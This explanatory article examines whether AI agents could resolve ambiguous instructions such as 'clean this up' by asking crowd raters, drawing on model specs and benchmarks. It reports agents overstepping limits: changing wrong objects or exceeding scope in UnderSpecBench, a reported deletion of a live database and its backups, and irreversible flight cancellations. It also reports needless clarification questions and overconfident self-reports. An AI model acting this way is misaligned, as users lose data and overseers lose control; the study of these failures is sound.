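# Asking a crowd what an ambiguous instruction means: human raters and AI assistants

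## The method and the problem it addresses

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks for a person, such as moving files, sending mail and editing documents. People give it instructions in ordinary language, which often allow more than one interpretation. When that happens, the agent can present the interpretations to people other than the user and act on the one they agree on. The idea borrows from crowdsourcing, which means splitting a job into small questions and paying many people, usually strangers working online, to answer them.

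Take a folder that a small team shares. It holds drafts of a report, some duplicates and a pile of charts that somebody exported from a spreadsheet. One of the drafts is open on the screen. A member of the team writes "clean this up" to the agent and adds nothing else. The agent could reasonably do any of these:

- A: sort the files into subfolders
- B: delete the duplicates and temporary files
- C: fix the formatting of the open document

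Each is a reading of the instruction, meaning an interpretation precise enough to act on. In A and B, "this" refers to the folder, and in C it refers to the document. The readings also differ in how much harm a mistake would do. If the agent does A when the user wanted B, every file is still there and somebody loses a few minutes, but if it does B when the user wanted A, one of the "duplicates" it removes may be the only copy with a colleague's comments.

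The case is plausible. The April 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, illustrates a misunderstood task with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025).

### The loop, step by step

The method has five steps. First, the agent has to detect the ambiguity by noticing that the words allow at least two plausible readings and that these call for different actions. The second condition prevents many pointless questions. For example, the user may want the folder tidy for herself or for a colleague who joins on Monday, but if the subfolders would be the same either way, there is nothing to resolve. An agent that sees only one reading skips the remaining steps and starts work.

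Next it lists the readings in a form that an outsider can judge. "Tidy the folder" would be useless as an entry because it repeats the ambiguity. Reading B needs to specify whether a duplicate is a file with identical contents or just a similar name, and whether deleted files go to a bin or disappear for good. The list should probably also include "none of these", because the user may have wanted something else, such as archiving the whole folder, and raters can't choose a reading that isn't listed.

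Then the agent asks the raters, who are people other than the user, to judge which reading is right. Each rater sees the instruction, the list and a description of the setting, and answers without seeing the others' choices. The description might be a sentence or two, such as "a shared folder of forty files, nine of them exact copies, one document open". Showing raters the files would tell them more but also expose the team's work to strangers.

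The fourth step combines the votes. Suppose the agent consults nine raters and requires seven to agree. If seven choose A, one chooses B and one chooses C, there is a consensus, meaning agreement that reaches a threshold fixed in advance. If the votes split five, three and one, A still leads, but there is no consensus and the agent has to fall back on something else. The threshold has to be set before the vote, because an agent that sets it afterwards can always choose one that its preferred option meets.

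Finally, the agent acts and tells the user which reading it used. Here it sorts the files, then writes that it took "clean this up" to mean sorting into subfolders. It adds that it deleted nothing and left the document alone, and explains how to undo the change. This message matters because the user had no part in the first four steps, so it is her first chance to say that the raters misunderstood her.

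No published system appears to run all five steps with a current AI agent. Researchers have studied the steps separately, and crowds ran some earlier assistants, such as Chorus, in which paid workers proposed replies and voted on them. Any claim about how well the five steps would work together today is therefore inferred from evidence about the parts.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

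An underspecified instruction leaves out something the agent needs to act safely, such as the target or the limits. Ambiguity, as in "clean this up", is one form of underspecification. Raters are more useful for some forms than others.

"Delete the old drafts" is vague because "old" has no sharp boundary, though the kind of action it calls for is clear. A draft from two years ago is old and one from this morning is not, but the meaning of "old" doesn't determine whether a draft from three weeks ago qualifies. Raters could still help, but the natural question would be how many weeks old a draft must be, and their answers would spread along a scale instead of clustering around a few options.

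An agent told to "send the final chart to the client" may simply lack information. The instruction has one precise meaning, but the agent has no record of who the client is. Crowd raters could not supply the name, however many were asked. The user could, and her old mail might contain it.

Real instructions mix ambiguity with vagueness and missing facts. If the raters settle on reading B, the agent still has to decide whether two exports of the same chart at different resolutions count as duplicates, which is vagueness, and whether a colleague still needs one of them, which is a missing fact. A vote for a reading narrows the problem but may leave much of it unresolved.

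### The intended reading and the common reading

The intended reading is what this user meant on this occasion, and the common reading is what most people would take the words to mean in that setting. The two usually coincide, since conversation would hardly be possible otherwise, and the method depends on this. They differ when the user has habits that the words do not show. For example, if she exports fresh charts every Friday, deletes the previous week's, and has always called this cleaning up, the intended reading is B. Raters who see only the instruction and a description of the folder may well choose A, and they could be right about the common reading.

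The agent aims for the reading the user intended. Many AI safety researchers define alignment narrowly, calling an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. By this definition, an agent that sorts the folder because it believes the user wants it sorted is aligned, even if she wanted the duplicates removed. Better information would have prevented its mistake about what she wanted, and consulting raters is one way to get that information. Consulting raters does not fix an agent that isn't trying to do what the user wants.

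The raters, though, supply information about the common reading. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who write "clean this up" about a folder like this one want it sorted. An ideal crowd would choose A every time, and the agent would do the wrong thing for the other 30. Hiring more raters would make the estimate of the common reading steadier, but it wouldn't help those 30 people.

### When a crowd is a candidate at all

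An agent that has noticed the ambiguity has four options. It can guess, as agents often do, which does no harm if the guess is right. It can ask the user, the one person who knows the intended reading, but this interrupts the user and delays the task. It can ask a crowd. Or it can take only a reversible step, such as moving the apparent duplicates into a subfolder for the user to look through later. This last option is attractive but not always available, because an email cannot be unsent, and moving a file in a shared folder may break a link that a colleague relies on. The agent can also combine options, for example by asking a crowd and then carrying out the winning reading in a reversible form.

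The user also has preferences about whether an agent should ask her what she meant. An agent trying to do what she wants would consider how much the choice matters to her, how confident it is in its best guess and how annoying she would find the question. It can get this wrong too, for example by staying silent when she would have welcomed the question.

If the user is at the keyboard, a crowd is hard to justify, because asking her one question gets a better-informed answer, probably sooner and for less money. A crowd becomes worth considering when she can't be asked. She may have sent the instruction at six in the evening and boarded a flight, while the team needs the folder at eight the next morning. Or the run may be a scheduled job that works through forty folders overnight and can't pause for questions because nobody built a channel for replies. In both cases the alternative to the raters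 is a guess or a reversible step, which is much easier to improve on than the user's own answer.

The case is different again when many users send the same instruction. A company whose storage product receives "clean this up" thousands of times a day could ask raters what it means once for each typical setting and reuse the answers, at almost no cost per user. The gap between the two kinds of reading also weakens the argument less here, because the company is choosing a default, and a default that has to serve everybody can hardly do better than the common reading. The minority of users it misreads still need an easy way to correct it.

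### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's instructions for handling ambiguous requests have shifted. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asked the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a post OpenAI published in March 2026, puts more weight on autonomy. When a model works as an agent, OpenAI expects it to fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

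The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. The accompanying post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models whose actions have larger consequences must understand the intentions and values of the people they work for, as well as interpret the specific instructions they receive. OpenAI now organises the text around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, this means more than following instructions literally. The model should use judgement where its understanding is incomplete. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants help comparing job offers. The model may rely on a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the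 assumption visible and lets the user correct it, which is very close to the report at the end of the loop.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi summarises the guidance for requests that remain unclear roughly as covering all the possibilities if feasible, seeking clarification as needed, or offering a safer alternative. Covering all the possibilities works well when the output is text, because a model can answer both versions of a question in two paragraphs. It works badly for the folder, because an agent that carried out A, B and C would have deleted files for a user who perhaps wanted only her headings fixed.

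The new text also warns against going too far the other way. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and tells GPT not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A consensus among raters is a similar prediction. It may be better than the agent's own, but the user still hasn't decided anything, and a natural extension of the rule would bar the agent from presenting the raters' vote as the user's choice.

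Some of the worked examples concern how much freedom an unclear instruction gives. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* recounts one in which a user tells the model to get a 150-dollar ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family; it has to admit failure and ask whether the user will pay. In another, the model proposes limits of 4,000 dollars and twenty-four hours before booking a business trip to London, and must then stay within them even when exceeding them would serve the user's interests. Other examples show that a small detail can sometimes make a question unnecessary. When a user has asked the model to stop her ordering sweets on impulse, it checks with her before ordering a chocolate cake but not before ordering cupcakes for her child's class.

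These statements describe OpenAI's aims. According to CNA, the company acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated document.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, leaves more to the model's discretion. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the company generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures, and hopes Claude can find the best action in situations rules would fail to anticipate. An instruction with three readings looks like such a situation when the user is absent. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, which seems to favour leaving a real choice to the user when she is present.

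In all of the OpenAI examples above, the model asks the user or relies on something the user said earlier. It never consults outsiders about what she meant, so asking a crowd would be an addition to the scheme, and it would fit poorly with another part of it. Clubic reports that the model must not repeat to third parties what a user told it in private: if a pregnant user wants colleagues to agree to a different restaurant, the model mentions dietary restrictions and leaves out the pregnancy. A question to raters is also a message to third parties, and the private details the agent would have to leave out may be the ones that reveal the intended reading.

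## Finding the competing readings of an instruction

Raters can't vote until the agent has a list of readings, so the first two steps of the loop limit all the later ones. In practice these two steps are done together. The usual test for ambiguity is to have a language model write some readings, merge the ones that mean the same thing, and check whether the rest call for different actions in the folder, shop or database where the agent is working.

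### Writing the list and merging duplicates

Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, built lists of possible readings for questions from r/NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit forum where people ask about anything, often before they know what they want to find out. They gave each question, without context, to two language models of different sizes, GPT-4o and Gemma 9B, and let the number of readings vary. Pooling the output of two different models gives a wider range of readings. They then merged overlapping readings.

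Their test for overlap comes from inquisitive semantics, a linguistic theory that defines a question's meaning by the information that would resolve it. Asking why cashiers don't sit at work overlaps with asking why they work standing, because some of the same information would resolve both. For an instruction, the natural equivalent is the set of outcomes that would count as carrying it out. Nearly the same folders would satisfy "Sort the files into subfolders" and "group the files by type", so the two can share one entry. "Delete the duplicates" and "move the duplicates to an archive" sound alike but leave the team with different files, so the agent should give them separate entries.

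A list like this can include readings that nobody would hold, or leave out the one the user intended. The omission is worse for a vote, because raters can skip an unsound reading with little effort but can't choose one that isn't listed. A "none of these" option would show the agent only that a reading is missing. An agent can inspect the folder before it writes the list, which gives it an advantage over the models in this study, since Srikanth and colleagues gave them only the question.

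One exchange from the forum shows how easy it is to overlook a reading. Somebody asked why the TI-84, a calculator used in schools, was still so "huge" after twenty years when a phone can do so much more. An answerer took "huge" to mean popular and explained that teachers want everybody to have the same tool, but the asker had meant bulky. An agent that listed only "popular" as a meaning would have concluded that the question was clear.

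Some methods run the model several times and collect the reading it adopts each time, instead of asking it for a list. This can miss unlikely readings by chance. If the model adopts a reading in one run out of ten, ten independent runs will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and it takes 29 runs to bring that below 5%. Asking for the whole list at once avoids this problem, since the model can include readings it rarely adopts, but the agent then has to get the probabilities another way.

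### Checking the readings against the environment

Whether two readings compete depends on the surroundings as well as the words. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) point out that "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous only when there is more than one cup. Their dataset, *AmbiK*, contains 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks for a robot, each paired with an unambiguous version. They count an instruction as ambiguous only if some step of the plan leaves a choice and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences.

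*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates doubt about which object is meant from doubt about what to do with it. With "Deal with the cup", it may be obvious which cup is meant but unclear whether to set it upright, move it or throw it away. "Clean this up" leaves both the object and the action unclear. The paper's dataset has 22,081 instructions for real indoor scenes, and in about a fifth of the ambiguous ones the action is the unclear part.

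The collection also includes instructions that only look ambiguous, such as one about "the chair by the window" in a room with several chairs. A detector that used only the words would wrongly flag it as ambiguous. Ding and colleagues had three people judge each instruction and kept only those on which all three agreed whether it was ambiguous. This makes the labels reliable but removes the borderline cases, which a working agent will often meet. They found that current language models built for 3D scenes struggled even with the remaining instructions.

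Entropy puts a number on the doubt that is left. It measures, in bits, how evenly the agent divides its belief among the readings: multiply each probability by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse, then add up the results. Suppose that for "clean this up" the agent gives 0.6 to A (sort the files), 0.3 to B (delete the duplicates and temporary files) and 0.1 to C (fix the formatting of the open document). Then

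H = 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 ≈ 1.30 bits.

Certainty would give 0 bits, and three equally likely readings would give about 1.58.

Now suppose the agent looks at the open document and finds that it is not a draft after all. It is a contents page that the storage program builds automatically from the folder, and it looks messy because the files lie in one long list. The only way to fix its layout is to sort the files into subfolders. A and C now need the same action, so the agent adds their probabilities and has 0.7 for sorting and 0.3 for deleting:

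H = 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 0.360 + 0.521 ≈ 0.88 bits.

The agent still hasn't resolved whether "this" meant the folder or the document. That ambiguity accounted for about 0.41 bits of its uncertainty, but the answer no longer affects what it should do.

Careless merging can make the entropy too high or too low. If A is listed twice in different words, with a probability of 0.3 each time, the entropy rises to 1.90 bits, although the added uncertainty is only about phrasing. If the agent merges B into A because both are kinds of tidying, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits and deletion, the one dangerous option, disappears from the list. The second mistake is much worse because the agent looks nearly certain and may skip the vote.

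Entropy also doesn't measure harm. An agent that gives 0.7 to deleting and 0.3 to sorting has the same entropy, 0.88 bits, as one with the numbers reversed, though a wrong guess does far more harm in the first case. A rule for when to ask has to account for the stakes separately.

### Four kinds of detector

The simplest way to detect an ambiguous instruction is to prompt the model to state its confidence, from 0 to 1, with every action. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, objects that a single number mixes two kinds of doubt. An agent shopping for a shirt may report low confidence because the shop stocks many similar shirts, or because the user never gave a colour or size, and only the second is a reason to ask the user. In his tests with GPT-5.1, stated confidence also exceeded the actual success rate under every method and on every benchmark,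 with average gaps of 24 to 66 percentage points.

A second family of methods uses what the model does rather than what it reports about itself. The agent runs the model several times on the same instruction, groups the answers by meaning and measures the spread. Ten runs on "clean this up" might propose sorting six times, deleting three times and reformatting once, which gives the same 1.30 bits as before. One variant first writes several clarified versions of the instruction, then answers each one several times. This helps separate ambiguity in the request, which makes answers differ between versions, from uncertainty in the model, which makes them differ even within a single version.

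Matsnev describes these methods but leaves them out of his comparison, because drawing several samples at each step of a long task multiplies the cost and the delay. This objection is weaker when the agent is asking a crowd, because it could sample just once, before it starts, and a dozen extra model calls would probably cost little compared with the wages of nine raters.

Robotics researchers have also used conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps a set of candidate actions large enough to contain the right one with a probability chosen in advance. The robot acts if only one candidate is left and asks for clarification otherwise. Ivanova and colleagues tried three versions of this and two simpler methods, and all five had trouble with the kitchen tasks. They suspect that the probabilities a model assigns to its own words are a poor guide to its uncertainty. The newest models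 they tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

Researchers can sample whole runs as well as answers. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed pieces of information from long tasks at which agents had shown some competence, ran agents repeatedly on the altered tasks and compared the end states. It classed an altered task as critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded but the end states differed, and benign if every run reached the same successful end state, because the agents had evidently worked out the missing information. Of 233 altered tasks from a simulated software company, 146 were critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign.

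In the remaining 18, removing the information had left a complete instruction with a different meaning. For example, a request for all users between 18 and 34 becomes a request for all users when the age limit is removed. Nothing in the wording shows that something is missing, and repeated runs agree with each other, so no measure of spread can detect the loss. The procedure is also hard to use outside the laboratory because it requires knowing the correct result and having a sandbox where failed runs do no damage.

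Pu and colleagues found a related problem with vague wording. When they replaced a detail with a phrase like "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, but when they deleted the detail altogether, agents sometimes noticed it was missing. This is discouraging for a method that starts from ambiguity, because an ambiguous phrase makes the missing detail harder to notice.

#### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

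In Matsnev's own detector, the model produces two numbers. Before choosing an action, it rates how incomplete the request is. A rating of 0 means the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means at least one preference is open, and 1 means critical details are missing. The model then gives its confidence in the action, as before. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask, however confident it is in the action. The model writes both numbers in a single pass, so the method works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden.

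He tested it on a simulated shop and a simulated household, with 100 tasks for each method in each setting. Half of the tasks were incomplete. He removed details such as colour or material from the shop tasks, and either the object or the place to put it from the household tasks, leaving instructions like "put a mug somewhere". Precision is the share of the agent's clarification requests that it made on incomplete tasks, and recall is the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked for clarification.

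| Model | Shop: precision | Shop: recall | Household: precision | Household: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 11% | 94% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 55% | 70% | 59% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69% | 83% | 74% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50% | 51% | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25% | 26% | 71% | 73% |

The models missed some incomplete tasks and asked for clarification on some complete ones. In the household setting, GPT-5.1 rarely asked needlessly but missed about half of the incomplete tasks. DeepSeek caught nearly all of them, but about four in ten of its requests were needless. In the shop setting, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B mostly asked for clarification on tasks that didn't need it.

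Matsnev sums up each pair of numbers as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On average, his detector beats the single confidence number by about 0.28 and a version that also uses earlier confidence by 0.21. This is a real improvement, but over weak baselines. An agent that asked about every task would have a precision of about 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 0.67. In the shop, only GLM-4.7 did better than that, with 0.76, and in the household the two best models reached 0.72. Always asking would be a bad policy for other reasons, but a detector that barely beats it should not yet be used on its own to decide when to pay a crowd.

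Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because each model would need its own setting, and probably a new one for each kind of task. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's recall in the household from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek's precision there rose from 59% to 80% with no loss of recall. The extra questions also seem to distract the model from its task. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, task success fell from 28.6% with the single confidence number to 27.0% with the two. In many failed runs, the model spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the action.

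#### Training a model to ask

A detector can also be trained. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, that monitors an agent's tool calls in simulated retail and airline tasks and decides whether to ask the user a question. After each question and answer, they measured how much more probable the model rated the user's true goal, and used that change as the reward. Not asking earned zero. This reward turns the entropy idea into a training signal, since a good question concentrates probability on the right goal. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions; otherwise, the model could have earned rewards for vague ones.

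With no clarifying questions, the small model's success rate was 15.4%. Before training, it asked 4.2 times per task and its success rate fell to 14.9%. After training, it asked 1.3 times per task and its success rate rose to 17.8%. Another version, rewarded for how good a judge thought its questions were, had a success rate of 13.2%, lower than with no questions.

These differences are small. Out of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, the gain over never asking is about two extra retail tasks and one or two extra airline tasks per run. The drop in needless questions is a firmer result, and it may also be more useful here, because every false alarm in the crowd method sends a question to several paid people.

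#### Testing both kinds of error together

Precision and recall can hide an agent's general tendency to ask or to act. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each sound task with a nearly identical one that contains a reason to refuse or ask. A model gets credit for a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and acting at random scores at most 25%.

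Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 59.5% of the 263 pairs, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. Ambiguous actions were harder than the average category. GLM-5 had the best score on them, 53.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 33.3%, although it led on missing details with 69.4%. Each category has between 30 and 39 pairs, so gaps of a few points mean little. But the gap between Gemini's two scores is large enough to suggest that noticing a missing detail and noticing a double meaning are somewhat different skills.

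Most models erred towards action. On average they handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly and 59.1% of the tasks that called for restraint. Gemini 3 Flash was the most extreme case, with 91.7% and 43.6%, and Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. The models were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only called for a report. An agent that decides when to consult raters would probably consult them too rarely, and no more often when the stakes are high.

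### What agents do when nothing makes them ask

The damage from undetected ambiguity is easiest to see when an agent is free to act. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark with 69 families of routine software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. Each family has 32 wordings, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about the target and two levels of potential damage, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The system and the correct action stay the same across the 32 wordings, so differences in behaviour come from the instruction. Ji and colleagues switched off the requests that normally ask a person to confirm each command. A program then compared the system before and after the agent acted, and recorded a violation if the agent had changed the wrong object or done more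 than the task needed.

Their abstract gives the violation rate as 55.8 to 67.8% "of runs", but the introduction gives it as a share "of acted runs", and the results show that the introduction is right. With Claude Code running Haiku 4.5, for example, 21.4% of all scored runs were safe successes and 27.0% were violations. The agent therefore acted in 48.4% of runs, and 27.0 is 55.8% of 48.4. Across all scored runs, including those where the agent asked, refused or stopped without doing anything, violations ranged from 27.0 to 46.3%, so the agents broke a boundary in fewer than half of all scored runs but in more than half of those where they acted.

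Unclear targets did by far the most harm. Among runs where the agent acted, the share of safe successes fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target to 8.6% at the vaguest level, and the share in which the agent touched a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Agents picked something plausible from the context and went ahead. Unclear intent was less damaging, with safe successes falling from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted almost as often when the stakes were high (64.0% of runs) as when they were low (65.5%).

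How often an agent asked depended on the model and on its harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, and Haiku 4.5 in 38.3% or 44.5% depending on the harness. The small model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it tended to stop after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex, unlike OpenCode, makes asking an easy option. If they are right, anybody building the crowd loop might get an agent to ask more often by adding a tool for questions, which is much simpler than training a new model.

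Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became less clear, but not as the action became less clear. In Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, the rate of clarification requests rose from 30.2% to 63.1% over the first three levels of unclear intent, then fell to 49.6% at the most unclear level. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can easily ask about a missing target, since it can see three branches and ask which one the user meant, while a vague verb gives it nothing definite to ask about. If they are right, making the agent write out the possible readings first may help most with vague verbs, because it would have to list sorting and deleting as possible meanings of "clean up" before deciding that it had no question.

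The benchmark recognises only one correct action per task, so it may count a sensible alternative as a violation. Two of the three models tested are smaller, cheaper ones, so the strongest current systems may do better.

In October 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues tested a newer and wider set in *AM-BENCH*. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran each version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and respected the limits in the complete version, even if it had never seen them.

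The agents' questions went unanswered, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of every run in which an agent asked something with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version.

| Version of the task | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
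| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have raised task completion by about 15 points on average when the goal was unclear, but by only about 3 points when the constraints were. An agent with an unclear goal tends to get stuck and leave the task unfinished, while one with unclear constraints usually finishes but breaks a rule along the way. When the constraints were ambiguous, agents completed 72.3% of the tasks, close to the 77.0% for complete instructions, but stayed within the limits in only 46.6% of runs.

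The gain for constraints is small because the estimate counts only questions that agents asked, and they hardly asked any about constraints. Since the success rate with missing constraints started at zero, a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in roughly 4% of those runs. A procedure that made them ask every time could recover much more, provided that whoever answered knew the constraints. Huang and colleagues assume a reply that restores the complete instruction. The user could give that reply, but a group of strangers usually couldn't, so the figures are optimistic for the crowd method.

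A missing goal does more damage at first than an ambiguous one, but the estimated gain from answers is also larger, at 24.1 points compared with 6.6. Part of the reason is probably that, as Pu and colleagues noticed, agents ask when information is missing but interpret an ambiguous phrase themselves instead of asking.

Pu and colleagues also gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, and models differed widely in how often they used it. GPT-5.2 used it in 97% of its runs on one benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash never used it on another. A language model acting as judge found that GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% of the runs where it asked anything, and that Gemini 3 Flash left out necessary questions in 31% of the runs where it asked. Asking more sometimes helped, as on software repairs, where GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked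 in 11% of runs, did not improve.

One sentence in the prompt changed how often Sonnet 4.5 asked questions. It asked 124 questions over 300 runs when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was very busy, and 266 when they told it that the user was sitting there waiting to help. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how much ambiguity it has detected. An agent told that it is addressing paid raters may ask at a different rate again.

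### Misreadings and execution errors

Agents also destroy things when they have understood the instruction. In a case reported in February 2026, a user told an agent to "organize" a desktop, and a faulty script deleted the photos on it. "Organize" has several readings, but even if nine raters had agreed that the user wanted the files sorted, the same script would have deleted the photos.

Other cases are harder to classify. Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS, in which an agent reportedly deleted the live database and its backups while working on a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. They treat it as a case of missing scope, because nothing in the instruction confined the agent to the test copy. Raters would surely have said that the instruction meant the test copy. But a vote would have helped only if the agent had noticed that its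 command could reach the live system and had listed the question for raters. It seems more likely that the agent saw nothing to ask about.

Agents can also notice a problem with an instruction too late. Liu and colleagues asked agents to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one, and seven models cancelled before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A careful agent would have checked the whole request before taking a step it couldn't undo. In tests where the reason to stop came up during the work, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output in 74% of the failures. A crowd consulted at the start can't prevent such failures, because it votes on the instruction before the reason to stop appears.

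UnderSpecBench gives some idea of how common such errors are. Even when the instruction identified the target uniquely, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs where they acted. Some of those instructions were unclear about the action, so not all of these runs contain execution errors, but a better reading of "this" would not have prevented the overreach. The rates were highest for tasks that used shared controls, such as traffic routing or alerts, because a change there affects more than the object the user named.

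In the shared folder example, agreement on reading B should therefore not be the last safeguard before deletion. The agent can list the nine files it is about to remove, compare them with what the raters were told, and move them to a bin instead of erasing them. If a faulty script removes a user's photos, she can then recover them regardless of how the raters interpreted her instruction.

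## What raters can know about another person's meaning

The raters have never met the user, but the agent treats their agreement as evidence of what she meant. The argument for doing so runs like this:

- The user chose her words as most people would in that setting.
- The raters understand those words as most people do.
- The raters know enough about the setting to apply that understanding to it.
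- So the reading they agree on is probably the one she intended.

Much everyday experience supports the argument. A stranger who hears a customer order "a coffee to go" knows roughly what she wants, and nine strangers would hardly disagree about it. But a vote tests some of the argument's premises better than others. If the raters split, they probably understand the words differently or are guessing at some fact about the setting. If all nine choose the same reading, usage probably varies little, which is also some evidence of what the user meant. However, they can easily agree and still be wrong about her, because they all lack the same information, such as her history with the agent or her habit of deleting old charts on Fridays.

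To measure how often people correctly interpret unclear statements, researchers need cases where the speaker later said whether the interpretations were right.

### Readings chosen on Reddit

Srikanth and colleagues found such cases in r/NoStupidQuestions by collecting exchanges in which one user asked a question, another answered, and the asker replied. In one exchange, somebody asked whether chiropractors are considered doctors. The answerer wrote about medical school and honorary titles, and the asker replied that they had wanted to know whether chiropractors can prescribe medicines.

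The researchers hired seven linguists to annotate 500 of these exchanges. Four of them saw only the question and the answer, and wrote the question the answerer seemed to have in mind. The other three also saw the reply. When the reply showed that the answer had missed the point, they rewrote the question to express what the asker wanted.

To see which readings answerers chose as a group, Srikanth's team went back to the full threads. A language model searched each top-level comment for a passage that answered each reading on the list. A comment with such a passage counted as support for that reading, multiplied by the comment's upvotes, which are clicks of approval from other Reddit users. If sᵢ is the total support for reading i, its probability is

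P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)],

a formula called softmax. The entropy of these probabilities then shows how divided the thread was. One of the researchers checked 100 of the model's matches and accepted 87.

Softmax exaggerates narrow leads. If one reading has a total of 12 and its only rival has 8, their shares of the support are 60% and 40%, but softmax gives them about 98% and 2%. Most of the threads had only two to ten comments, so one popular comment could make a reading dominant. The answerers could also read earlier comments, so unlike raters, they did not choose independently.

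Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a check that more closely resembles the crowd method. They took the 50 questions with the lowest entropy and the 50 with the highest, and showed two native English speakers only each question and its list of readings. The speakers scored every reading from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to be what the asker wanted to know. Their scores were more spread out on the questions that had divided the threads, so outsiders seem able to notice that a question is unclear. The two speakers agreed only moderately about the readings, with a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some disagreement was to be expected, because half of the questions were included for being unclear. Still, two people with the same first language and the same list can rank the readings rather differently, which is partly why a crowd needs more than two people.

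Human answerers apparently thought about why a person would ask a question in a way that language models did not. They mostly took "Why can't I get drunk?" as a question about how the asker was drinking, while models brought up the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

#### What the askers' replies show

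Two results seem to count against the crowd method. Most of the answers that drew feedback from the asker addressed a reading other than the dominant one, and the linguists' rewrites were always further in meaning from the dominant reading than the original question was.

But a reply doesn't always mean approval, since askers also reply to correct a misunderstanding, as the person with the calculator did. An average answer addressed 44% of the readings on the list, or about four out of nine, so most answers would touch on a non-dominant reading whatever the asker thought of them. The linguists also wrote their rewrites only for exchanges in which the answer had failed. If an asker has just rejected an answer, it isn't surprising that the question they meant differs quite a bit from the popular one.

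Replies to answers about non-dominant readings were 11% more likely to express satisfaction on high-entropy questions than on low-entropy ones. This fits the reasonable expectation that the dominant reading is a weaker guide when the vote is divided. But the result compares unclear questions with clear ones, so it doesn't establish that askers preferred non-dominant readings to the dominant one.

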